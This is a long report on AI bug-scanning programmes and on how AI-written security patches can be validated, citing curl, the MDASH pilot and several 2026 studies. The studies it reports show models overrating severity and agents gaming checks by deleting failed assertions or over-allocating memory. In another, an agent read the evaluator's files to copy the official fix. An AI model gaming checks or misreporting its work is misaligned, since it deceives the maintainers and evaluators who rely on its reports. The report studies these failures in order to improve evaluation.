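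VulnCheck's last measure is exploitation. It knows of attacks using only two of the 442 CVEs. One is an SQL injection flaw in the publishing software Ghost that lets a stranger read a site's database without logging in. The low count could mean that most of the bugs are of little use to attackers, or that defenders found and fixed them first, so it does not help much in deciding whether the programme is worthwhile.

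### From bad reports to too many good ones

The best test of the criticism that the programme shifts work onto maintainers is a project that has been through the change, such as curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data over the internet. In February 2026 GitHub (2026), which hosts much of the world's open-source code, reported that curl had ended its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for valid reports. AI-generated submissions had multiplied, and each took hours to check.

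Other projects had the same problem. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, while some were now receiving hundreds at once. Many submitters could not answer a maintainer's questions about the flaw, so maintainers could no longer rely on asking the reporter, normally the easiest way to resolve a doubt.

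Robinson later told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers had gone from sorting through poor reports to facing a flood of relevant ones. Robinson dated the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected users access to stronger models. The better reports did not necessarily describe serious flaws. In May, Cornelißen recounts, curl's maintainers spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and were left with one low-severity vulnerability.

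Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. These reports are no longer embargoed, so attackers can read them as soon as the maintainers can, but anyone can help judge the report or write the fix.

curl also joined OSS Scanner, and on 5 November received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what followed. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, filed the 45 reports as separate public issues over several days, with some scripting and a lot of manual work, to soften the effect on the team. The maintainers then assessed each one.

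When VulnCheck published its criticism, curl had made 34 of the reports public. It had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still waiting. By 18 November the maintainers had reached an initial verdict on all 45:

- five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were bugs with no security significance in the maintainers' view;
- three were not bugs;
- one was completely wrong, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

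Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. VulnCheck uses curl's rejections to question the 94.2% rate, but they are not a fair test of it because no outside firm had reviewed these reports. Curl's 91% rate for real problems is close to the firms' 94.2%.

Anthropic judged 85 of the 97 findings in its pre-launch sample good enough for its programme, whereas curl's maintainers accepted five of 45 as vulnerabilities. Part of the gap may be due to curl itself. The project recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability and now classes unlikely scenarios as ordinary bugs more often. Curl is also a single, heavily examined project that may have few serious flaws left. But Stenberg notes that about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. He concludes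 that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

The label matters because a confirmed vulnerability needs an advisory, usually a CVE identifier, and research into which versions contain it, while an ordinary bug can wait. Stenberg also finds that the AI reports are far too long, even when the issue is simple, and that many describe problems no user has ever run into. Some came with a usable fix, but more often a person had to work through the report and write one. Thirteen days after the email arrived, eleven of the bugs were still open.

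### Overstated severity

People use severity ratings to decide which findings to look at first, so a systematic error in the ratings affects every later step. Garrity reported in June that Anthropic had acknowledged Claude's ratings ran higher than those of outside reviewers. According to VulnCheck figures cited by Cornelißen, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

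Those percentages may not describe the same findings. Anthropic's ledger has a maintainer's rating only when the maintainer supplies one, typically by publishing a security advisory. A maintainer who considers a report an ordinary bug has no reason to publish an advisory, so the least serious findings tend to be missing from the maintainers' figure. That would make the real disagreement larger than 40 percentage points. But maintainers also have their own reasons to rate flaws in their software as minor, and they can be wrong too.

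Garrity also objected that the ledger gave ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer without the CVSS details behind them. CVSS builds a score from separate judgements, such as whether an attacker needs to log in first and whether a user has to open a file. Including these judgements would let readers see whether Claude tends to assume a more powerful attacker or worse consequences, and would make disagreements between the ratings easier to correct.

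Overrating severity does the most damage when people choose which findings to review first. Anthropic gives outside firms the critical and high-severity findings first, but if nine in ten candidates have those ratings, the rule hardly narrows the choice. A maintainer with 40 "high" reports has the same difficulty. Even a brief severity check by somebody other than the model would help before the queue is sorted, but that again requires a person to understand each finding.

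curl's batch does not follow this pattern. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low and one as medium, and the maintainers lowered only the medium one among those they accepted. With curl, the overstatement was in calling so many of the bugs vulnerabilities at all. A project that asked only for critical and high findings would have avoided the whole batch, provided that the model rated other projects' bugs as soberly.

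### Checking first: the MDASH pilot

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, piloted a Microsoft system codenamed MDASH, which uses several AI models to find flaws. The pilot cut thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), one of Microsoft's models scanned the code of six projects, and GitHub's security laboratory removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then verified the remaining findings by hand and worked out a specific fix for each before anyone contacted the maintainers. The manual checking averaged about two days per project. The projects, which included ImageMagick for processing images and Netty for handling network connections, had all received money from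 a GitHub security fund.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws (56%), compared with Anthropic's 12%, but only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached an official release. Anthropic's main dashboard counts fixes that maintainers have "created and released", although its glossary refers only to a patch that has landed. Measured by releases, the pilot's share is 14%, close to Anthropic's 12%. The timing also differs, and a pilot with six funded projects is much easier to manage than a programme with 680. The figures fit the idea that checked reports with suggested solutions get fixed sooner, but they cannot prove it.

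The same laboratory at Microsoft has used MDASH on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes the resulting reports, which led to 33 CVEs and 38 fixes accepted into the kernel. The researchers also built eight working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Such an exploit is usually enough to settle whether a bug matters, but it takes skill to build and is dangerous if it leaks.

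Neither project's researchers say how many valid findings they discarded. Reducing thousands of candidates to 99 must have removed repeats and false alarms, but it may also have removed real flaws that nobody had time to confirm. Anthropic's outside review also spares maintainers repeats and false alarms, but it leaves some real flaws unreported while findings wait in a queue.

### Who bears the cost of checking

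An ImageMagick maintainer in the pilot said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on the fix, according to 商傳媒. If Anthropic's 3,225 direct reports each took that long, maintainers would have spent roughly 1,600 to 3,200 hours reading them. The estimate excludes the duplicates that Anthropic later removed from its total, which maintainers also had to read. Maintainers still had to read the 1,862 reports that went through outside firms, but the firms had already reproduced the problems and filtered out false alarms at Anthropic's request.

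In the MDASH pilot, Microsoft and GitHub did the checking. They spent two days per project, which produced an average of 16 or 17 reports. That is about an hour per report if one researcher did the work, or most of a working day if all seven did, including time spent on findings they discarded. At even an hour each, one full-time person would need about 14 years to check the roughly 28,000 candidates that Anthropic has neither reported nor had reviewed. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, and a company that can pay to run the scans is better placed to pay for triage than a volunteer. But checking alone would not be enough. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depends entirely on maintainers' limited time.

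Some organisations have tried to put a team between the scanner and the volunteers. In August 2026 the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, used Claude Mythos 5 to scan 230 of its code repositories in three days. The foundation expected AI-generated reports to arrive anyway, so it preferred to run the scans itself, on terms the projects set (Apache Software Foundation, *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, 2026). Its security team worked on threat models for the projects, which should prevent some of the complaints that maintainers made to Anthropic. A donation from Anthropic helped pay for the work. The security firm Trail of Bits has gone further by doing some of the repairs. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists 51 reported issues and 64 proposed code changes, though a maintainer still has to review each change.

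curl has no such team in front of it. Its maintainers do the first assessment themselves and rely on the public for help with the minor reports. Stenberg does not regret joining OSS Scanner, since somebody else would probably have found and reported the same bugs. But after several days of filing, and many more hours of assessment by his colleagues, for five low-severity vulnerabilities, he wrote that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

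## How can a security fix be shown to be correct?

The maintainers of curl knew their code well enough to reject the OSS Scanner fix that would have created a vulnerability. A project that receives many machine-written fixes also needs checks that rely less on how well its maintainers know the code. Several such checks exist, but each covers only part of what makes a fix correct.

### What a fix has to achieve

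A correct security fix has to meet three claims:

- the flaw is gone on every path through the program, including paths the report did not mention;
- the program's intended behaviour is unchanged;
- the change adds no new flaw.

The survey *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) counts a patch as effective only if it meets all three. It also cites earlier research that found about 12% of security patches defective; 7% did not fully fix the flaw and 5% introduced another. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* sorts AI-written patches into outcome categories based on the same claims.

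Evidence for one claim about a fix may not support another. For example, showing that the flaw is gone doesn't show that the program still works, because deleting the vulnerable feature would remove the flaw but break the program for anyone who used that feature.

An oracle is any test or procedure used to decide whether a fix is correct. A plausible patch compiles and passes the available tests but may not be correct. A root-cause fix removes the underlying defect, while a symptom fix only prevents the demonstrated failure.

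### A worked example

A hypothetical chat server receives login messages and chat messages. Each type has its own route through the parser, but both routes call a shared function that copies the message into a 64-byte buffer (a reserved block of memory) without checking its length. A longer message therefore overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may allow an attacker to take control of the server. The proof of concept is a 200-byte login message that crashes the server. According to the documentation, the server should reject any message over 64 bytes with an error.

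Three developers each propose a fix. The first adds a length check to the login route, but a 200-byte chat message can still cause an overflow. The second changes the shared function to copy only the first 64 bytes. This prevents the overflow, but the server now acts on incomplete messages without reporting an error. A command to delete "/backup/old" could be cut short and delete "/backup" instead. The third makes the shared function reject long messages before it copies anything.

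| Check | Guard on the login route | Silent truncation | Length check in the shared function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the 200-byte login message | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Existing tests, all with short messages | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| New test: a long login message must produce an error | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Fuzzing both routes for crashes | Fail, if the fuzzer tries a long chat message | Pass | Pass |
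| Variant search for other routes to the same copy | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Comparing old and new versions on short messages | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Comparing with a trusted fix on long messages | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Static analysis for unchecked copies | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A model as judge | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Proof that no copy overruns the buffer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
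| Proof that the server also rejects every long message | Fail | Fail | Pass |

All three are plausible patches if the only checks are the proof of concept and the existing tests. Truncating the input is an easy mistake to make. When Meta introduced its benchmark AutoPatchBench in April 2025, it used almost the same bug as an example, with an eight-byte buffer, and offered truncation as the straightforward patch. That may well be fine in Meta's snippet, which has no stated rule for long input. Truncation is wrong in the chat server only because the documentation requires an error, and a search for crashes would not reveal that requirement.

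### Replaying the proof of concept

The easiest check is to repeat the original attack on the fixed program. A clean result counts only if the test ran properly, because a program that failed to start will not crash on the malicious input either. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore records each repeated attack as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and counts timeouts and failed builds as inconclusive. Some flaws appear only intermittently, so an attack may fail once even if the flaw remains.

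*The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses a stricter version. The proof of concept must work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. This shows that the patch, rather than an accident of the set-up, stopped it from working. All 23 patches in a small trial passed. But the guard on the login route would also pass, because the test never sends a chat message. The paper does not present the result as a measure of correctness.

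A real bug in the programming language mruby closely resembles the toy example. mruby translates a program into simpler instructions and then runs them. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the translator should pack them into a list. Because of a miscount, it sometimes did not, and the part that runs the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and crashed. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent's fix, which added a check at the point of the crash. The developers had instead corrected the miscount.

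The agent's patch stopped the reported crash but guarded only one of several routines that read arguments, so a similar operation on arrays still read memory it should not have. The patch could also cause wrong results, because if the first argument was a real list, the new check accepted it and mruby treated that list's contents as all the arguments.

Agents may often patch the crash site because the crash report points there. In an older benchmark of 300 flaws, Shen and colleagues found that 81% of the patches by OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, changed a function named in the crash report. Developers had fixed 92 of the flaws elsewhere, but in 64% of those cases the agent still changed a function named in the report and passed the replay. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, but a replay cannot distinguish them from patches like the one for mruby.

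### Existing tests

A project's existing tests can catch regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it. Passing tests are evidence that a fix has preserved intended behaviour, but only the behaviour they cover. The tests are likely to cover little of the behaviour around a vulnerability, since thorough tests there might have exposed the flaw earlier.

In *Vul4Py*, Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these tests add. They collected 100 real vulnerabilities from 60 Python projects and paired each with an exploit test and the project's own tests of normal functions. The exploit test had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one, while the functional tests had to pass on both. They then tried six repair approaches, ranging from a single language model request to agents that could run the code and revise their work.

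Across all six, 119 patches passed the exploit test, but 15 of these, about one in eight, failed the functional tests. Two of the researchers compared the remaining 104 with the developers' fixes and judged 98 (94%) equivalent. The other six patches worked on the tested inputs but left out conditions that the developers had handled. The researchers did not inspect the 15 rejected patches this way, and they acknowledge some may have been correct but failed a brittle test.

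Existing tests were much less informative in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026), which used 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each of three Claude models, about 95% to 97% of the patches passed the project's existing tests, including many that later failed tests written specifically for the bug.

### New tests written for the fix

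Experienced developers usually add a test when they fix a flaw. Often they specify what the program should do when given the proof of concept, and the test checks for that result. Simply replaying the proof of concept shows only that the program no longer crashes.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an incorrect AI-written patch to PHP's range function, which produces a series of values. Given the decimal number 9.9 and the text "0", the function should count down from 9.9 to 0.9. A bug made it crash on some mixtures of types. The patch raised an error whenever either argument reaching the vulnerable code was not text. This stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests, but it would have broken programs that relied on passing a number with text, which PHP permits. The developers' new test caught the mistake by comparing the output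 with the expected ten numbers.

The study used 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, all with such a test. Three repair systems, each running on GPT-4.1 and on Claude Sonnet 4, made five attempts at every vulnerability. They produced 2,952 patches that blocked the proof of concept and passed the existing tests. Of these, 1,250 (42%) failed the developers' new tests, with the share ranging from 32% to 50% depending on the system and model. The researchers attributed 680 of the failures to violations of the program's specification (as in the PHP case), 515 to a misidentified root cause, and 55 to poor coding practice.

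This seems to conflict with Vul4Py, where 94% of the patches that passed both tests were judged correct. Much of the difference probably comes from the exploit tests. Vul4Py took its exploit tests from the developers' fixes, so they already check for the right behaviour and are closer to the new tests in the C and C++ study than to simply replaying an exploit. Yu, Shi and colleagues judged about 90% of the 1,702 patches that passed those new tests to be functionally correct, though some were slower or clumsier than the developers' versions. That is close to 94%, despite the different languages and methods.

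The remaining 172 patches evaded a check without solving the problem. Some deleted the failed assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition it relies on is false. Others reserved far more memory than the program needed, so a faulty calculation no longer ran past the end of it. When these are added to the 1,250 failures, up to 48% of the patches accepted by replay and existing tests appear to have been wrong. The true figure may be lower, because a test can reject a valid fix merely for printing a different error message.

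Better models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Le and colleagues found that the share of bugs for which the patch blocked the proof of concept rose from 78% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 90% with Claude Opus 4.7, while the share for which it passed the developers' new tests rose from 44% to 61%. About a third of the Opus patches that stopped the attack still failed the new tests, so replaying the attack alone would make the task look nearly solved.

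These studies can use the developers' tests because the flaws are old. For a newly discovered flaw, somebody has to write the test, which means deciding what the program should do with input that nobody planned for. For the chat server, the documentation specifies the correct behavior. When documentation doesn't, a maintainer may have to decide.

### Fuzzing and variant search

Fuzzing the changed code can reveal attacks that the report did not cover. The fuzzer usually starts from the proof of concept and tries thousands of variations, while a tool called a sanitizer stops the program whenever it misuses memory. A crash is strong evidence that something is wrong, though it may come from an unrelated bug. If nothing crashes, the fuzzer has found no memory error with the inputs it tried. It would not detect truncated messages or a page shown to the wrong user, and it may never reach the second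 route.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) combined fuzzing with expert grading to see what automated checks miss. The researchers gave 178 C and C++ vulnerabilities to several repair systems, including Codex and their own system, Kumushi, both running on GPT-5.2. Together, Codex and Kumushi produced 349 patches that passed the replay and the existing tests. Twelve hours of fuzzing per bug, starting from the original crash, eliminated 44 of them.

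Graduate students with experience of vulnerability research graded the other 305 patches. For each bug, three raters worked out the root cause and then assessed the patches without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they judged that 57 of these patches (19%) fixed only the symptom. Including the 44 that fuzzing had caught, 29% of the patches accepted by replay and existing tests had a known weakness. Codex and Kumushi were statistically indistinguishable on the automated checks, but when the raters preferred one system's patch, they chose Kumushi's 64% of the time.

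Symptom fixes leave the program in a state its developers did not intend. In the audio library libsndfile, a malformed file could give a block size that did not match its number of channels, which led the decoder to write past the end of its memory. Kumushi rejected such files when reading the header. Codex's symptom fix accepted them and blocked the individual writes that went too far, although Codex had identified the better check earlier in its reasoning. A symptom fix is not necessarily exploitable. None of the 57 crashed in twelve hours of fuzzing, and some may block every practical attack. Deciding which fixes count as symptom fixes also involves judgement, and any two raters agreed on about 81% of the labels for Codex and 86% for Kumushi.

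Many weak fixes are at the crash site, so a patch's location can suggest whether to examine it more closely, but it cannot show whether the patch is correct. In another case, involving the library libxml2, Codex and Kumushi both changed the same part of the code, but only Kumushi's patch prevented the faulty subtraction in all circumstances. Codex's patch worked only after the parser had marked itself as finished. A correct fix may also be in a different place from the developers' version.

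Variant search means looking for other ways to trigger the same flaw. A reviewer might list every function that calls the vulnerable one, or search the program for the same mistake. P2PATCH automates an adversarial version in which one agent writes a fix and another tries to defeat it with a different exploit. Later versions of the fix must block each exploit that worked. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested P2PATCH on 101 C, C++ and Java vulnerabilities. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one.

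The researchers scored the final patches with a separate set of exploits that the agents had never seen. Among exploits that the official fix blocks, P2PATCH blocked 84.7%, compared with 78.1% for Claude Code working in a single pass. The gap was wider among exploits that get past the official fix, where P2PATCH blocked 62.5% and Claude Code blocked 42.1%.

Such exploits show that developers' fixes are an imperfect standard. The Java library plexus-utils used to unpack archives without checking where each file would end up. A 2016 fix required the destination path to begin with the name of the target folder. But it compared characters rather than folders, so if the folder was called "target", a file bound for a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" passed the check. The project fixed this in 2025. A tool that matched the 2016 fix exactly would have reproduced the flaw. A failed search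 for variants does not prove a fix correct either, because it shows only that one attacker found nothing within its budget.

### Differential testing

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. Comparing the versions before and after a security fix is useful for ordinary inputs, where the fix should normally change nothing. It is less useful for malicious inputs. The old chat server crashed on long messages, so its behaviour cannot show whether the new one should reject or shorten them.

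Benchmarks avoid this problem by using the developers' fix as the second version. AutoPatchBench contains 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities that fuzzers found. It checks a candidate patch against the developers' fix by comparing values inside the running program as well as its results. Meta tried several models on 113 of the simpler cases. About 60% of the cases yielded a patch that compiled and stopped the crash, but only 5% to 11% yielded one that also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and the comparison. Those models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of current ability.

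Meta checked the comparison method against the judgment of security experts, who examined 44 patches that had survived the fuzzing and accepted five. The comparison also accepted those five, and it rejected 32 of the 39 that the experts rejected. It accepted the other seven, so more than half of the 12 patches it accepted were wrong in the experts' view. In this small sample, the comparison was much more reliable for discarding bad patches than for certifying good ones. It may have accepted some bad patches because some crashing inputs never reached the code that the developers had changed, which left nothing to compare.

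A patch can also differ harmlessly from the developers' version. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, audited the evidence in 33 studies of patch validation, most of them about ordinary software bugs. In one of these studies, PatchDiff, researchers compared 877 plausible patches with the developers' versions and found suspicious differences in 260. They examined 77 of those by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do. Automatically rejecting all 77 would have hidden that uncertainty.

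Shen and colleagues combined several of these checks on 213 tasks. The three best agents blocked more than 97% of the original proofs of concept. Their success rates fell to between 75% and 82% when the patches also had to block other crashing inputs generated by fuzzing, and to roughly half when the patches also had to pass the unit tests and match a trusted fix on harmless inputs. The second drop was at least as large as the first, which suggests that broken behaviour deserves as much attention as missed attacks. Across all 11 agents, judging patches by the proof of concept alone overstated success by an average factor of 1.83. That factor is probably lower for everyday bugs, because the tasks were deliberately difficult: the true fix always lay outside the functions named in the crash report.

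### Static analysis, model judges and formal proof

A static analyser, such as a code scanner, could follow both routes in the chat server and warn that chat messages reach the copy without a length check. Unlike a fuzzer, it needs no malicious input to do so. It also finds some mistakes that testing would almost always miss. In one patch from the study by Yu, Shi and colleagues, an AI system added a check for numbers that had grown too large, but the check relied on an overflow that the C++ standard leaves undefined. A compiler may assume that such an overflow never happens and remove the check. A static analyser with a suitable rule would flag this mistake.

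A clean result means only that the tool found none of the mistakes it has rules for. The tool does not check whether truncating a message is acceptable unless someone has written a rule about it.

A language model can address that broader question because it can read the documentation along with the patch. *EviRepair* (2026) uses one model-based agent to write the fix and another to review it. The reviewer sees the diagnosis of the flaw, the changed lines and the test results, but not the writer's reasoning, which might lead it to accept a mistake. The system also turns the diagnosis into acceptance criteria before the patch is written, and it records any claim it could not confirm rather than treating it as settled.

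The reviewer may make the same errors as the writer even though it doesn't depend on the writer's reasoning. Both agents rely on the same diagnosis, and if they run on the same model, they may also misread the documentation in the same way. A model's approval is an opinion. If the model finds an input that breaks the patch, that is much stronger evidence because anyone can run the input.

Formal proof offers the strongest evidence that a fix is correct. A proof tool shows mathematically that a stated property holds for every possible input, so an attacker cannot violate that property with an input the developers missed. But the stated properties must cover everything the fix is supposed to do. For example, a fix that truncates long messages would satisfy a proof that no copy overruns the buffer. If long messages should produce an error instead, someone must state that as well. The proof also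 relies on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and any code it does not cover.

It is particularly difficult to state that a new version should behave like the old one except where the old one was wrong. Meta points out that no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent. Practical tools prove narrower properties, or explore a limited number of paths with symbolic execution, which replaces inputs with symbols and works out the conditions that lead to each path. Symbolic execution can also be hard to apply. In the Kumushi experiment, a competing repair system relied on the symbolic execution tool KLEE to locate flaws, but KLEE could compile 68 of the 178 targets and gave usable output for only five. A proof about one small copying function is far more realistic than a proof about the whole server.

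### Why the author should not control the tests

Most of these checks need someone to decide what the right result is, and a developer who misunderstands the problem can make the same mistake in both the fix and its tests. The developer who thinks truncation is harmless may write a test that expects the first 64 bytes of a long message, and the faulty patch will pass it. One of the studies that Wu and colleagues audited found that novice human programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they were given but failed others.

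Another study in the audit measured the effect with AI-written tests on 449 ordinary programming tasks. Among the patches that passed the generated tests, 22% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% of those by GPT-4o failed tests that the researchers had withheld. When the models used the generated tests to revise their patches, each gained 22 more passes, but only eight of Claude's and nine of GPT-4o's also passed the withheld tests. The revisions helped a little, but the score on the generated tests greatly overstated the improvement.

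Showing a check to a patch's author has a similar effect. Le and colleagues gave an agent readable proofs of concept for 62 bugs in Go programs. The share of patches that blocked the attack rose from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' unseen tests rose only from 42% to 48%. The proof of concept is still worth giving to the author because it helps with the repair, but once the author has worked towards blocking it, success is no longer independent evidence that the fix is complete. Vul4Py's success rates need the same caution, because its agents could run the tests used to evaluate their patches.

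Control over the test environment matters as well as control over the tests. In one early set-up, Le and colleagues gave an agent access to a folder that also held the evaluator's files. The agent read a configuration file that led it to the developers' patch, and it produced identical changes. In another run, an agent found a closely related earlier fix in the project's history, as a sensible human developer would. A new vulnerability has no official fix to copy, but the same kind of access could let whoever writes the fix change a test or the script that reports the result. In an older PHP benchmark covered by the audit, the tests ran on the same interpreter that the repair system had just patched, so the patch could affect the test results.

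The remedy is to keep the agent that writes a fix from also judging it. In P2PATCH, the agents can propose patches and exploits, but a separate program runs them and decides the outcome. Le and colleagues recommend giving the author and the evaluator separate storage, so that the author can read only what someone has chosen to share. *The History Is the Detector* lacked this separation. The AI worker transcribed the program's output for all 23 replays itself, and the researchers did not rerun them. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests that buyers ask vendors whether their scores include tests written by maintainers, and whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history.

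Withheld tests can also give wrong results. In one case, an agent correctly fixed a flaw in the web framework Fiber and updated a test. When the evaluator tried to insert the developers' test into the same file, the two edits conflicted and the benchmark recorded a failure. In another project, researchers strengthening the tests for 500 tasks found that the new tests for 53 of them depended on details of the developers' own patch. Someone should therefore find out why a test failed before rejecting the fix.

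For a new flaw, someone other than the patch's author should ideally write down the expected behaviour before the patch exists. The person who triages the finding is well suited to this because they have already reproduced the problem. In the chat server, they might specify that a 64-byte message must arrive intact by either route and that a 65-byte message must produce an error. The author can add further tests, which will help catch later regressions, but those tests are part of the work under review.

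## How often are AI-written fixes correct?

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a test in which two leading AI models wrote clean fixes for security flaws 26% of the time. In September the security firm Trail of Bits reported that 86% of a set of patches from the same test blocked the attack. The figures are based on different definitions of success and different sets of patches, and neither is a good estimate of how often an AI-written fix for an ordinary flaw is correct.

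### The FLAWED study

The acronym in the title of 1Password's study, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet wanted flaws that were too new to be in the models' training data and too complicated to fix with one line. They chose six in open-source software, all made public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. The official fix for each one changed several files, functions or code paths.

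| Software | What an attacker could do | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain higher privileges from an ordinary account | 7.8 |
| Google Chrome | Escape the browser's sandbox, with some action by the user | 8.3 |
| Apache ActiveMQ, a messaging server | Run code after logging in | 8.8 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Spring AI, a library for building AI applications | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
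| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent | Run code by planting instructions in text the agent reads | 10.0 |

ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted every repair in three modes: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of a validator, and exploring the code freely. For each flaw, the researchers wrote nine prompts that imitated different kinds of developer and varied in how complete and accurate their information was. With 20 attempts at each combination, the two models produced 6,480 patches.

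An automated check then searched the record of each attempt for signs that the model had looked up the official fix. The researchers left the 400 flagged attempts out of the results, which was reasonable because nobody can look up the fix for a newly discovered flaw. Leaving them out made little difference, since the overall rate would have been about 31% even if all 400 had counted as clean fixes.

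1Password reports that 26.0% of the remaining 6,080 patches removed the flaw without adding a new one or otherwise changing the program's behaviour. Another 20.1% removed the flaw but made some other mistaken change, such as rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or did both. In *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, 山下 (2026) reports that 51.5% of patches left the original flaw open and 4.5% added a new one.

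An attempt cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including automated validation. At a 26% success rate, each clean patch cost between $8 and $11. This low price doesn't include the work of identifying which patches are clean.

The study tested many patches but covered only six vulnerabilities, and 1Password says the rate of clean fixes varied considerably among them. A thousand attempts at the Exim flaw give a precise rate for that flaw but are little help in predicting the rate for another mail-server bug. The average across the study also depends on the mix of prompts the researchers chose.

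### Fragile fixes

More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile, 1Password's term for patches that block the way to a dangerous operation but leave the operation in place.

The Spring AI flaw is the clearest example. The library passed text from users to an evaluator, a component that runs expressions as code. Both models often dealt with this by neutralising certain characters in the text first. That stops the proof-of-concept attack, but an attacker who finds a malicious expression without those characters can still get through. The better fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that cannot run dangerous expressions.

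If a third of the clean fixes are fragile, about 17% of all patches were both clean and robust. 1Password displays a 17% figure on its research page. Like other symptom fixes, fragile fixes are not necessarily failures, since a maintainer facing an active attack might sensibly ship one as a stopgap.

### Objections to the prompts

The Trail of Bits review appeared on 15 September. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler summarises the review's main complaints: some prompts contained instructions to apply the wrong fix, some barred the models from testing their work, and the researchers used only the default reasoning settings.

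Wrong instructions reduced the rate of clean fixes. 1Password found that it fell to 15% when the prompt misstated the cause of the flaw or the direction of the fix. According to 山下, the rate was 24.7% when the prompt gave no guidance about the fix and 7.4% when it contained a plausible but mistaken fix. In some of those runs, the model followed the prompt despite contradictory information from its own tools.

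But the bad prompts explain only a small part of the low average. Even with guidance that the researchers had verified, the rate rose to only 31%. Wrong guidance is also a realistic risk, as the mistaken fix in curl's OSS Scanner batch showed. A fair summary would give the figures for good and bad guidance separately, as 1Password's web page now does.

The effect of the ban on testing is harder to assess. Le and colleagues found that telling an agent how to build and test a C or C++ project raised the share of patches that blocked the attack by about 20%. They also warned that such help raises success rates without bringing patches closer to what the developers intended. The ban may therefore have lowered the share of patches that stopped the supplied exploit more than the share of clean fixes.

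A model told to reason for longer might well have done better, but nobody has rerun the study to find out. The closest evidence comes from PatchBench, a benchmark by Shen and colleagues, where raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the best agent's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Spending more is not the same as reasoning harder at each step, but the result suggests that the remaining failures have some other cause.

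1Password replies that this first phase modelled the constraints a developer might plausibly face, including default settings, cost limits and mistaken information. It concedes that those constraints may have held the tools back, and says a useful next question is whether stronger verification would change the outcome. It has released all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded.

The company also revised the paper on 26 October, and the new title limits the claim to "complex, novel vulnerabilities". Keith Hoodlet, one of the three original authors, took no part in the revision. Oddly, the version by Mierczuk and colleagues gives their hypothesis as a failure rate above 30%, while the current web page gives it as a success rate above 67%. Both could be true, but the first reads as a prediction that the models would do badly and the second as a prediction that they would do well.

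### Objections to the grading

Each patch received one grade from a fresh session of the model that wrote it and another from the rival model. The researchers averaged the two grades, partly because the models differed in how they graded their own work. Averaging reduces the effect of one lenient grader but doesn't correct a mistake that both graders make.

Davi Ottenheimer criticizes this method in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*. His best evidence comes from the paper, where the researchers report that the automated grades matched their human review only 65.9% of the time.

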